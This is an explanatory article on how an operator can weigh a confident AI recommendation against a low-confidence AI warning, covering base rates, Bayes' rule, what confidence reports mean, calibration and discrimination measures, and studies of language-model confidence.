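# Weighing a confident AI recommendation against a low-confidence AI warning

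## The decision when two AI systems disagree

Operators of automated systems often use one AI system to propose actions and another to check them for danger. In a self-driving car, a planning program chooses the path while a separate monitor predicts collisions. When a software agent carries out tasks on a computer by issuing commands, a checker may inspect each command before it runs. The decision is hard when the system that operators normally follow recommends an action with high confidence and the other raises only a weak warning against it. The warning may be a false alarm, or it may be the only sign of an accident that the first system has missed.

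*Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2017) uses disagreement between two AI driving systems as a warning to the driver. The primary system was the first generation of Tesla's Autopilot, and the secondary system was a neural network trained on recordings from Tesla cars. Each system produced a steering angle, and a display notified the driver when the two angles differed by more than a fixed amount. The size of the disagreement predicted 90.4% of difficult disengagements, moments when the driver or Autopilot ended automated steering in a situation that human reviewers judged challenging. The notification showed the driver when to pay attention but not which system to trust, and neither system reported its confidence in its steering angle.

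An operator can often pause to check before deciding whether to proceed or stop. A 2026 episode illustrates how useful a check can be, although it involved only one AI system. According to NDTV's *How An AI-Generated Intelligence Report Almost Triggered US-China War* (2026), which relays a CNN investigation, an analyst working with a US special operations command used a chatbot that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo, and the resulting report described the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials went back to the underlying information, found the error and called off the operation.

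### Base rates, hit rates and odds

How much a warning should count depends on three frequencies. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) reports two of them for a working checker that flags invalid shell commands, the typed instructions through which an AI agent operates a computer. In a test on 9,930 commands, the checker flagged 95.8% of the invalid ones, which is its hit rate (the share of dangerous cases in which a system warns). It also flagged 10.0% of the valid ones, which is its false-alarm rate (the share of safe cases in which a system warns).

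The remaining frequency is the base rate, or how often the danger is present before either system produces any output. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 commands and 50 of them are invalid, a base rate of 5%. The checker will flag about 48 of the invalid commands and 95 of the 950 valid ones, so about a third of its 143 flags are right. An operator who has just seen a flag needs to know this share, called the positive predictive value, which is far below the 95.8% of invalid commands that the checker flags.

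Doctors use the same quantities under other names. In course material from the University of California, San Francisco, the hit rate is called sensitivity, the probability that someone with the disease tests positive. Specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative, or one minus the false-alarm rate. Westover, Shapiro and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rule of 100* that these figures show how likely the disease is only when combined with its probability before the test. They add that people who read and write medical papers often get this wrong.

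Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, does the combining. It is easiest to use with odds, which set the chance that something is true against the chance that it is not: a probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. The rule also needs the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a signal occurs when the danger is present than when it is absent. For the command checker this is 95.8 divided by 10.0, or about 9.6. Bayes' rule is then a multiplication:

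odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

If the odds that a command is invalid are 1 to 19 beforehand, a flag raises them to 9.6 to 19, or roughly 1 to 2. That is a probability of one third, which matches the count. This probability depends heavily on the base rate. If only 1 command in 1,000 were invalid, a flag from the same checker would be right about once in a hundred times. The probability also depends on the false-alarm rate. Althoubi reports that a version of the checker that abstains when unsure kept the hit rate at 95.8% and lowered the false-alarm rate to 7.0%. At a base rate of 5%, about 42% of that version's flags would be correct.

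### A running example

In a hypothetical operation, 1 case in 100 is dangerous. The primary system recommends proceeding in 98% of safe cases and 30% of dangerous ones. The secondary system warns in 4% of safe cases and 40% of dangerous ones. The counts for 10,000 cases are as follows.

| | Danger present | Danger absent |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 100 | 9,900 |
| Primary recommends proceeding | 30 | 9,702 |
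| Secondary warns | 40 | 396 |

Stopping always prevents the accident, but it carries a loss of 1 unit whether or not there was any danger. Proceeding when the danger is present leads to an accident, which carries a loss of 50 units.

The operator now faces a case in which the primary confidently recommends proceeding and the secondary gives a low-confidence warning. The primary recommends proceeding in almost a third of the dangerous cases, while the secondary misses 60 of every 100 dangerous cases and issues most of its warnings when nothing is wrong. The table does not show how often both signals occur together. That number depends on whether the two systems tend to err on the same cases, a tendency known as dependence.

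### The rule that any warning stops the operation

One way to settle such conflicts is to always follow the warning. Civil aviation has a rule of this form for TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system that tells an airliner's crew to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In 2002 a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154 collided near Überlingen in Germany, killing all 71 people on board. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* recounts that the Tupolev's system had advised a climb, but the crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. The 757 crew obeyed their own system, which had also told them to descend. The article quotes the German investigators, who write that TCAS II provides only one procedure after such an advisory, which is to follow it, even if this means departing from the controller's instructions.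 Such an advisory is a definite command rather than a weak warning, but the rule is relevant here because it doesn't leave the crew to weigh one instruction against the other.

Some self-driving car designs work the same way. The monitor in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) predicts what will happen over a number of steps if the car carries out the planner's command. If any predicted step breaks a safety condition or makes the mission impossible, the monitor rejects the command, and the car slows down and stays in its lane.

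The drawback of such a rule is that it interrupts the operation. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compared several driving architectures, including a basic one that disengages the main driving channel whenever a safety channel predicts a collision. The basic architecture detected the dangerous paths but could not continue the journey afterwards. In the running example, the rule would stop the operation in 396 safe cases and 40 dangerous ones, and would not stop it in the 60 dangerous cases in which no warning comes.

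Stopping unnecessarily can also cause harm, for example on a motorway. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety case behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams. In a simplified version of the design, radar, camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) each feed a separate channel, and the car makes an emergency stop only if at least two of the three channels request it. This rule is meant to keep a single false detection from triggering an emergency stop. An operator with only two systems cannot use it to settle a disagreement, because neither side has a majority.

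The response to a false alarm can harm a bystander. Salon's *AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions* (2026) describes the case of Taki Allen, a 17-year-old in Baltimore. In October 2025, an AI-enhanced surveillance camera identified his bag of crisps as a gun. Police officers drew their weapons, forced him to his knees and handcuffed him before they found the bag.

Designers who worry about false alarms can suppress warnings too much. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona (US National Transportation Safety Board, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). The car's manufacturer had fitted it with automatic emergency braking, which was in effect a second system, but Uber had switched it off for automated driving, the Los Angeles Times (2018)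 reported. The newspaper also cited the investigators' preliminary report, which states that emergency braking was not enabled while Uber's cars were under computer control, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". As a further safeguard against false alarms, Uber's own software delayed any planned braking for one second while it alerted the human safety driver, at a point when hard braking could still have softened the impact, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. The driver braked only after the collision. Needless braking was a real problem, but Uber's remedy discounted every warning by the same amount, however much harm ignoring it could cause.

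*Assured autonomy* (2025) recommends treating the level at which a monitor intervenes as an open trade-off among missed dangers, false alarms, delay and the workload of human reviewers. A rule of always obeying the warning fixes that trade-off in advance, putting the avoidance of missed dangers above the other three.

### The argument for following the more confident system

The rival rule is to compare the two confidences and act on the higher one. This is a standard method for combining classifiers, which are programs that assign inputs to categories. *Native Language Identification using Stacked Generalization* (2017) calls it "highest confidence" and cites a textbook for it. Experiments also support the rule. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, had 38 people judge separately which of two displays contained an odd item and state how confident they were. He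 then paired them on paper and took the more confident member's answer for each item. These answers were right 69.88% of the time, against 67.82% for the better member of each pair. *Joint Decision-Making in Robot Teleoperation* (2025) found the same advantage across 3,160 such pairs in a task where people chose which robot to control, and the less confident answers there did about as well as random choice. For language models, Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Answer Selection for Improved Reasoning in Multi-LLM Systems*, choose among several models' answers using a score based on the probability each model assigns to its own answer. They report gains of roughly 3 to 5% on three question-answering benchmarks.

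Applied to a confident recommendation and a weak warning, the case for the rule rests on four premises:

1. The two confidences measure the same thing.
2. Both confidences are accurate.
3. Once the primary has made its confident recommendation, the weak warning adds nothing that matters.
4. The likelier state of the world settles the action.

If all four conditions hold, the operator should proceed. The primary system's confidence means that proceeding is probably safe, the warning does not change this, and nothing else affects the choice.

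Koriat's experiment was designed to make confidence ratings comparable. Both members of a pair answered the same question and rated their confidence on the same scale, and he adjusted the ratings so that everyone had the same average and spread (the unadjusted ratings gave the same pattern). A planner and a danger detector may have no common scale. A single system can also report low confidence for different reasons. A survey in *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) presents clinicians with an AI prescriber that has low confidence because several drugs are defensible, and with one that has low confidence because its training data contained few patients like this one.

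Choosing the more confident answer can also reduce accuracy. When Koriat tested pairs on items that most people got wrong, the more confident answers were less accurate than those of either member. On a task that asked which of two lines was longer, the more confident answers were right only 17.10% of the time, compared with 34.21% for the less confident answers. People had been more confident in the answer most people would give, which was wrong on these items. Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches its record of being right.

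Dissent can carry information even when it comes from the less accurate system. In an image-recognition test by Fridman and colleagues, the secondary classifier was wrong on 29.0% of images and the primary on 25.2%, but on the images where they disagreed, the primary was wrong 62.4% of the time. A human judge, assumed in the experiment to be always right, could cut the overall error to 10.7% by checking only the disputed images. Checking the same number of images at random would have left it at 19.3%. Dismissing weak dissent does look reasonable in a worked example from *Group Decisions based on Confidence Weighted Majority Voting* (2020). One student votes to acquit a suspect and reports a 76% chance of being right, while two others vote to convict with confidence barely above that of a coin toss. Weighting the votes by confidence yields an acquittal at 75%, so the two dissenters together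 lower the confidence in acquittal by one percentage point.

The premise about the likelier state is the easiest to overlook, because experiments of this kind count all mistakes equally. In the running example, an accident is 50 times as bad as a stop. The probability of danger is 1% before either system produces any output, so an operator who acted only on the likelier state would not stop until the evidence had raised that probability above 50%.

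Each of the next four sections tests one of these premises, in the order of the list.

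## What a confidence report can mean

An operator who follows the more confident system assumes that both confidence reports measure the same thing, but often they do not. Suppose a warehouse fire detector reports a fire with low confidence. "Low confidence" could mean at least four things, and each calls for a different response.

A confidence report may refer to the probability that the danger is present. If 9% of several thousand earlier alerts with similar readings were real fires, a 9% chance of fire is a well-founded estimate. Rechecking the same readings will hardly change it, so the operator can go straight to comparing the harm of a fire with the burden of an evacuation.

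A confidence report may give the probability that the system's own output is right. For a detector that chooses only between "fire" and "no fire", this converts easily into the probability of danger, as long as the operator notices which output the confidence applies to. A detector that is 60% confident in "no fire" leaves a 40% chance of fire, which can be higher than the chance implied by a low-confidence "fire" warning. The conversion is harder with more than two possible outputs. If a camera system is 40% confident that a white cloud is steam, the operator needs to know how the other 60% divides between smoke and harmless dust. A planning system's confidence is even less directly related to danger, because it may concern only whether a route is the shortest.

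A confidence report may describe the evidence behind a number. A fire detector with a dirty lens might report a 9% chance of fire, but that figure is close to a guess. Cleaning the lens or sending someone to look could change the estimate a lot in either direction, so a check is much more useful than it would be if the 9% were well founded.

Or "low" may be a label with no fixed numerical meaning. A manufacturer might attach it to every score below 0.3 without comparing the scores with actual fires. The operator then has to look up how often past alerts with this label were real. In the running example, too, the words "confidently" and "low-confidence" have no numbers attached, and the operator knows only how often each system produces its output in safe and dangerous cases.

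### Likelihood and confidence in intelligence and climate reports

Intelligence analysts faced this problem long before it arose with AI systems. In 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office, took this to mean about a 65% chance. When he asked members of the Board of National Estimates, they gave figures from 20% to 80%, as Collins recounts in *Words of estimative probability*.

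US intelligence agencies now have a rule that separates the probability of an event from the quality of the evidence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence set it out in a directive, ICD 203. The directive, *Analytic Standards* (2015), assigns a percentage range to each of seven likelihood terms. Confidence is a separate judgement about the basis for the estimate, including the quantity and quality of the sources and the analyst's understanding of the topic. To avoid confusion, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

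The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) makes a similar distinction. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, tell authors to base confidence on the strength of the evidence and the degree of agreement. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high", and readers should not interpret it as a probability, since likelihood has its own scale. Authors should not write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they do not know. By the same rule, a blocked sensor should not output 50%. Authors should present low-confidence findings only for areas of major concern, and should carefully explain why they present them.

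The same word can stand for different ranges at different institutions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) adds another scale in a prompt, printed in full, that asks language models to rate their own answers.

| Term | US intelligence | IPCC | Language-model prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% | 60–70% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% | 30–40% |
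| Very unlikely ("really unlikely" in the prompt) | 5–20% | 0–10% | 10–20% |

"Danger unlikely" means a chance of at most a third on the IPCC scale, but up to 45% on the ICD 203 scale.

Official definitions have not ended confusion about what confidence means. The National Intelligence University (NIU, 2024) reports that US agencies disagree about the criteria for high, moderate and low confidence, and that much the same factors determine confidence and likelihood. It considers some combinations of the two nonsensical, such as a hypothetical low-confidence judgement that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow.

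High certainty and low confidence can go together. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, briefed President George W. Bush about a suspected nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. Analysts were virtually certain that the site was military, but they had found no other parts of a weapons programme, so Hayden offered the assessment with low confidence, and Bush decided not to strike. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017), which recounts the episode, explains such cases by how far a judgement depends on what the analyst believed beforehand. A doctor can be almost sure that a patient does not have a rare disease simply because the disease is rare, without having run any tests.

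An AI system can be confident simply because most cases are safe. In the running example 99% of cases are safe, so a primary system with no working sensors could report 99% confidence in safety every time and be right 99% of the time. Its confidence would be accurate but would contain no information about the specific case. A weak warning based on a live reading would then be the only evidence the operator had about that case.

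### The estimates before the bin Laden raid

In spring 2011 US officials had to judge whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2013) examines the estimates President Obama heard from his advisers. The leader of the CIA team put the chance at 95%, and the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. Most people seemed to be at about 80%, though some went as low as 40% or 30%. Obama complained that the discussion was adding confusion instead of certainty, and he settled on fifty-fifty.

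Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a single probability is enough for a choice that has to be made immediately. They imagine a player who wins a prize by drawing a red marble from one of two urns that look the same, one with 40% red marbles and the other with 80%. The chance of winning is 60%, and anyone who treats it as lower is giving the worse urn extra weight for no reason. By the same logic, if estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% are equally credible, a president should act on their average, 69%. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider the common preference for known odds over unknown ones a mistake. They think people should apply caution when judging how bad each outcome would be, without changing the probabilities.

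The average leaves out why the estimates differ. The lowest estimate, 40%, came from a "Red Team", a group with instructions to question the evidence, and Friedman and Zeckhauser think it should have counted for less. Without it, the average rises to 78%. Morell was cautious partly because he had taken part in the debate over Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction.

The average also doesn't show whether the estimates rest on the same evidence. Obama's advisers had probably seen much the same intelligence. Friedman and Zeckhauser contrast this with two imaginary analysts who both start from a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns that the country is secretly importing arms and raises the estimate to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40%. Averaging gives 35%, but an analyst who knew both facts would presumably go above 40%.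 Averaging the outputs of two AI systems with different sensors can understate the danger in the same way.

A single figure also doesn't show how far the estimate might move if more information arrived, which Friedman and Zeckhauser call its responsiveness. They describe several situations in which the chance that bin Laden is in the compound is 70% today. In one, analysts have exhausted their sources, and in a month the estimate will be 60%, 70% or 80%. In another, there is a 35% chance of confirming within the month that he is there, a 15% chance of ruling it out, and a 50% chance of learning nothing new. The president has much more reason to wait in the second situation, because he may soon get a definite answer. The fire detector with the dirty lens also differs from the well-founded 9% in responsiveness.

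### How language models report confidence

A language model can supply several confidence figures for the same answer. One comes from token probabilities. A model writes text in short pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter B serves as the confidence in answer B. For longer answers, researchers combine the probabilities of all the tokens, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists several formulas for doing so. Many commercial models do not give users access to these probabilities.

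Another method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, show that this can underestimate confidence when a question has several correct answers. In their example, a model asked 20 times for the active ingredient in Tylenol answers "acetaminophen" 18 times, which gives a confidence of 0.9. Asked for a non-prescription headache drug, it again gives 18 correct answers, but 6 are acetaminophen and 12 are ibuprofen. The estimated confidence in acetaminophen is then only 0.3, although the model is right just as often. Similarly, if a hazard checker's repeated answers were split among brake failure, tyre failure and a blocked road, each hazard would get a low score even though every answer was a warning. Wang and colleagues reduce the problem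 by adding up the probabilities of several likely answers.

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a number. This works with any model, but the result can differ greatly from confidence measured by agreement or token probabilities. When Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on questions with one correct answer, it was right 48.0% of the time. Its average confidence was 51.3% when measured by agreement, 77.6% by a formula based on token probabilities, and 94.8% when the model stated it. On questions with six correct answers, accuracy rose to 61.7%, while confidence measured by agreement fell to 35.9%.

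Confidence reports from smaller models can be worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found average stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. In other experiments, stated confidence has performed better than token probabilities, but *Same Answer, Different Confidence* shows that which one looks better can depend on the choice of measurement, even for identical answers.

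Stated confidence may also measure how likely a model is to stand by its answer, rather than how likely the answer is to be right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence. Each model then decided whether to show its answer to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". Kumaran scored how well token probabilities and stated confidence each separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, token probabilities scored 0.62 to 0.80 and stated confidence scored 0.53 to 0.65. Stated confidence was better at predicting whether the model would later stand by its answer, and the same pattern appeared in four reasoning models. A primary system's "95% confident" may therefore partly indicate that it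 would repeat its recommendation if asked again.

### Stated and internal confidence compared

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) compared stated and internal confidence across 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, each model gave an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 10. The researchers tested whether this score rose and fell with the probability the model assigned internally to its chosen answer, whether the two were close in size, and whether the score matched the share of correct answers. On two further tasks with free-form answers, they measured internal confidence by how much the meaning varied among five sampled responses.

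When the researchers averaged the scores for each combination of task, model and prompt, the two kinds of confidence had a correlation of 0.48, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. On individual questions, the average correlation was 0.135. The lower figure is the relevant one for an operator, who decides about individual cases.

Chat assistants usually have extra training to follow instructions, and models with this training gave less accurate confidence scores. Their stated confidence differed from their accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average, compared with 19 for models without it. Many of their scores were near the top of the scale, which made it hard to tell a reliable answer from a doubtful one. Agreement between the two kinds of confidence did not guarantee accurate answers. On a task about humorous misspellings of names, the two moved together fairly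 closely even though the models did rather badly.

Criticism, approval and irrelevant remarks in the prompt all raised the models' stated confidence and weakened its connection to the internal probability. Telling the models to report their internal probabilities made no significant difference. Where both figures are available, Zhang and colleagues suggest flagging the answer or collecting more samples when stated confidence is high but the internal probability is low. They do not treat the internal probability as the truth, since it can be inaccurate too. All the models were publicly available, so the numbers may not apply to the leading commercial systems.

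Even poorly calibrated scores can be useful as weights. In a small additional test, Zhang and colleagues took 16 answers to each question from another model, GPT-4.1-nano. A simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 75.3% when answers counted for 3, 2 or 1 votes depending on whether the model described itself as "very confident", "moderately confident" or "uncertain". Weighting each vote by a confidence score from 0 to 10 raised it to 78.3%. Zhang and colleagues present this only as an illustration. All 16 answers came from one model using one scale, so the test provides no evidence that an operator can weigh one system's score directly against another's.

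## Calibration, and when confidence can serve as a weight

An operator can weigh two systems' reported probabilities of danger against each other only if those probabilities are accurate. A single report is hard to fault, because a 20% chance of danger is compatible with either outcome, so errors show up only over many cases. If a system is perfectly calibrated, danger is present in 20% of the cases where it reports 20%, and likewise at every other level. The same test works for a system that reports the probability that its own answer is right.

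### Measuring calibration

Suppose a hazard detector produces these ten forecasts.

| Case | Forecast chance of danger | Danger present? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| 2 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| 3 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| 4 | 90% | No | 0.81 |
| 5 | 90% | No | 0.81 |
| 6 | 20% | Yes | 0.64 |
| 7 | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| 8 | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| 9 | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| 10 | 20% | No | 0.04 |

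The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts forecasts into groups with similar values and compares each group's average forecast with how often the danger was present:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of forecasts in the group) × (gap between average forecast and observed frequency)

Danger was present in three of the five cases with a 90% forecast, or 60%, a gap of 30 percentage points. It was present in one of the five cases with a 20% forecast, or 20%, a gap of zero. Each group has half the cases, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.15.

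The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the danger was present and 0 if it was not. The squared errors in the table add up to 2.45, so the Brier score is 0.245. Lower is better on both measures.

The ECE depends on how wide the groups are, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out within a group. It also treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, therefore add a version that counts only groups in which confidence exceeds accuracy. The direction of the error matters to an operator because a primary system causes accidents when it overstates safety and needless stops when it understates it.

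*ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports Brier scores for language models current in the first half of 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, with 82.7% of answers right, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103. A human tester got 70.5% right but scored 0.105, which would have ranked among the top three models. Much of the models' error came from questions whose answers they could not have known. They tended to report 25% confidence on these, the benchmark's equivalent of "I don't know", but were right far more often.

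### Recalibration

If a system's errors are consistent, an operator can correct them using a record of past scores and outcomes. Platt scaling does this by fitting an S-shaped curve:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × score + b))

Here *a* sets how steep the curve is and *b* moves it sideways. Because the method estimates only two numbers, it works with little data, but it can correct only distortions that roughly follow this shape. Isotonic regression fits a step function, which can take any form as long as it never goes down as the score goes up. It needs more data because it can fit the noise in a small sample.

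Isotonic regression fitted to the ten forecasts above would change 90% to 60% and leave 20% unchanged. The ECE would fall to zero and the Brier score to 0.200. These scores are no evidence about an eleventh case, because the correction was fitted and scored on the same ten cases.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by fitting the correction on 634 questions and scoring it on 952 others. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The researchers took the most common answer and averaged the confidence of the responses that gave it.

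| GPT-5-mini's stated confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.182 | 0.211 |
| After Platt scaling | 0.048 | 0.179 |
| After isotonic regression | 0.077 | 0.174 |

Platt scaling produced the lower expected calibration error, but Xu and colleagues chose isotonic regression for its lower Brier score. They used the corrected confidence to decide, question by question, whether to take the model's answer or the majority answer of a few human raters. Their best rule for choosing was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. The study was too small to show that such a difference was real.

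The gain was small for two reasons. People had little to add, since they were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The model's confidence was also distributed in much the same way over its right and wrong answers, so recalibration brought confidence closer to accuracy on average but could not show which answers were wrong.

### Discrimination

A system can be perfectly calibrated and still useless, like the primary system with no working sensors that always reports 99% confidence in safety. Danger was present in four of the ten cases above, so a detector that reported 40% every time would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.240, slightly better than the original detector's 0.245. The recalibrated detector scores 0.200, better than both, because it is calibrated and also reports higher probabilities for dangerous cases.

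The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a hazard detector, it is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. The ten forecasts contain 24 such pairs. The dangerous case scores higher in 12 of them and ties in 10, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. The detector that always reports 40% scores 0.5. Some papers, including *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), use "calibration" for this ability to rank cases, so a claim that a system is "well calibrated" can refer to discrimination or to calibration in the usual sense.

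Recalibration doesn't improve discrimination in any useful way. Platt scaling normally keeps all the scores in the same order, and isotonic regression at most merges neighbouring ones. Poor calibration is therefore easier to repair than poor discrimination. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) found that, on several models that answer questions about medical images, the confidence method that best separated right from wrong answers was among the worst calibrated. Xu and colleagues found poor discrimination on three sets of questions about detecting deception, where every confidence method they tried had an AUROC of about 0.50. An operator could not have used those scores, however adjusted, to tell which of the model's judgements to doubt.

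Discrimination also depends on when a system is asked for its confidence and whose answer it is rating. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the confidence that models reported before and after solving a problem. In mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.500 before solving and 0.791 afterwards, so a checker's confidence is probably more useful once it has done the check. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer was attributed to the user and as high as 60% when it was attributed to the model. A primary system that rates its own recommendation may have the same bias.

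### The switch point

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) worked out how much discrimination, which they call metacognitive sensitivity, helps someone who receives advice. In their model, a person who is right with probability *h* gets advice from an AI system that is right with probability *m*. The AI's confidence is expressed in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. It follows a bell curve with an average of μ₁ when the AI is right and a lower average of μ₀ when it is wrong, with the same spread σ in both cases. The further apart the two averages are relative to σ, the better the discrimination.

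The person should follow the AI only when its confidence is above a switch point, c*. At this point the AI is exactly as likely to be right as the person:

log-odds(c*) = (μ₁ + μ₀)/2 + σ² × [log-odds(*h*) − log-odds(*m*)] / (μ₁ − μ₀)

Suppose a person is right 55% of the time (log-odds 0.20) and an AI is right 66% of the time (log-odds 0.66), with μ₀ = 0, μ₁ = 2 and σ = 1. The formula gives 1 + (0.20 − 0.66)/2, or 0.77, which corresponds to a confidence of 68%. When this AI states 68%, its chance of being right is therefore 55%. Someone who simply compared the two confidences would start following the AI at a stated 55%, and would take its advice between 55% and 68%, where their own judgement was better.

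The model also implies that a less accurate adviser can be more useful than a more accurate one. Suppose a person is right 55% of the time. An AI that is right 66% of the time but whose confidence is uninformative raises joint accuracy to 66%, since the best policy is always to follow it. An AI that is right 55% of the time but whose confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly (an AUROC of 0.99) raises joint accuracy to 77%, because the person can tell when to ignore it.

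Li and Steyvers tested this with 110 people, who each watched 100 short animations and named the most common of four colours. After answering, they saw an AI's answer and confidence and could change their minds. When the AI was 66% accurate, participants' final accuracy was 67% with an AI AUROC of 0.5 and 78% with an AUROC of 0.99. Their final accuracy was also 78% when the AI was 55% accurate and had an AUROC of 0.99. Participants saw the correct answer after every trial, so they could learn how well the AI's confidence predicted whether it was right. Operators who guard against rare accidents seldom get such feedback. Still, the result suggests that a secondary system shouldn't be dismissed just because it is often wrong. If its confidence reliably drops when it is wrong, its occasional strong warnings deserve more attention than its weak ones.

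Good calibration across many questions may not help in choosing among several answers to the same question. A model that solves a certain problem in 60% of its attempts and reports 60% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no reason to prefer one attempt to another. Wang, Zuo and colleagues tested whether confidence helps in such a choice by having models answer repeatedly and weighting each answer by its confidence. One model, trained with a method called RLCR that rewards stated confidence for matching correctness, had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the five models compared, 0.065, on a set of 500 mathematics problems. But weighting its answers by confidence gave an average accuracy of 67.5% across the benchmarks, compared with 68.3% for a simple majority vote.

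The researchers' own method, RLCM, trains a model to widen the gap in confidence between partial solutions likely to succeed and those that are not. This model's ECE on the 500 problems was about twice as high, at 0.133, yet weighting raised its accuracy from 73.3% to 74.8%. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of ranking from that of calibration, because the RLCR model was worse calibrated than the RLCM model on harder mathematics problems.

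### Calibration in cases of disagreement

An operator needs the primary system's confidence to be accurate in cases where another system objects. Average calibration doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a primary system reports 95% confidence in each of 1,000 cases and is right in 950 of them. A secondary system disagrees in 100 of the cases, including 30 of the 50 that the primary got wrong, so the primary is right in only 70% of the disputed cases.

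| | Cases | Primary right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary agrees | 900 | 880 | 97.8% |
| Secondary disagrees | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The primary's expected calibration error is zero, but its confidence is 25 percentage points too high when the systems disagree. The primary image classifier that Fridman and colleagues tested was also much less accurate on disputed images than on images in general.

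*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) explains that calibration always depends on how cases are grouped. A system that reports the base rate for every case is calibrated if all cases form one group, but only perfect probabilities are calibrated for every possible grouping. In the running example, the primary recommends proceeding in 9,732 cases, of which 30 are dangerous, so a calibrated primary would report 99.7% confidence in safety. That figure is an average over cases with and without a secondary warning, but the operator's case has a warning.

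Following the more confident system isn't a reliable rule, even when both systems are calibrated. In the next example, system A reports 90% confidence in 50 of 100 cases and 60% in the other 50, while system B reports 70% in every case.

| | A reports 90% (50 cases) | A reports 60% (50 cases) | All 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| B right | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| More confident system right | 45 | 20 | 65 |

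Both systems are perfectly calibrated, but the rule follows B exactly where B is weakest, so it is less accurate than either system alone. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a more general theorem that no fixed, nontrivial rule for combining the calibrated confidences of two or more predictors can guarantee doing at least as well as the worst of them.

An operator could try to learn which system is better in which kind of case. According to Nalisnick and colleagues, this moves the difficulty to whoever chooses, who must know both systems' strengths well enough to tell where each is better. That becomes impossible if one system relies on information the chooser cannot observe.

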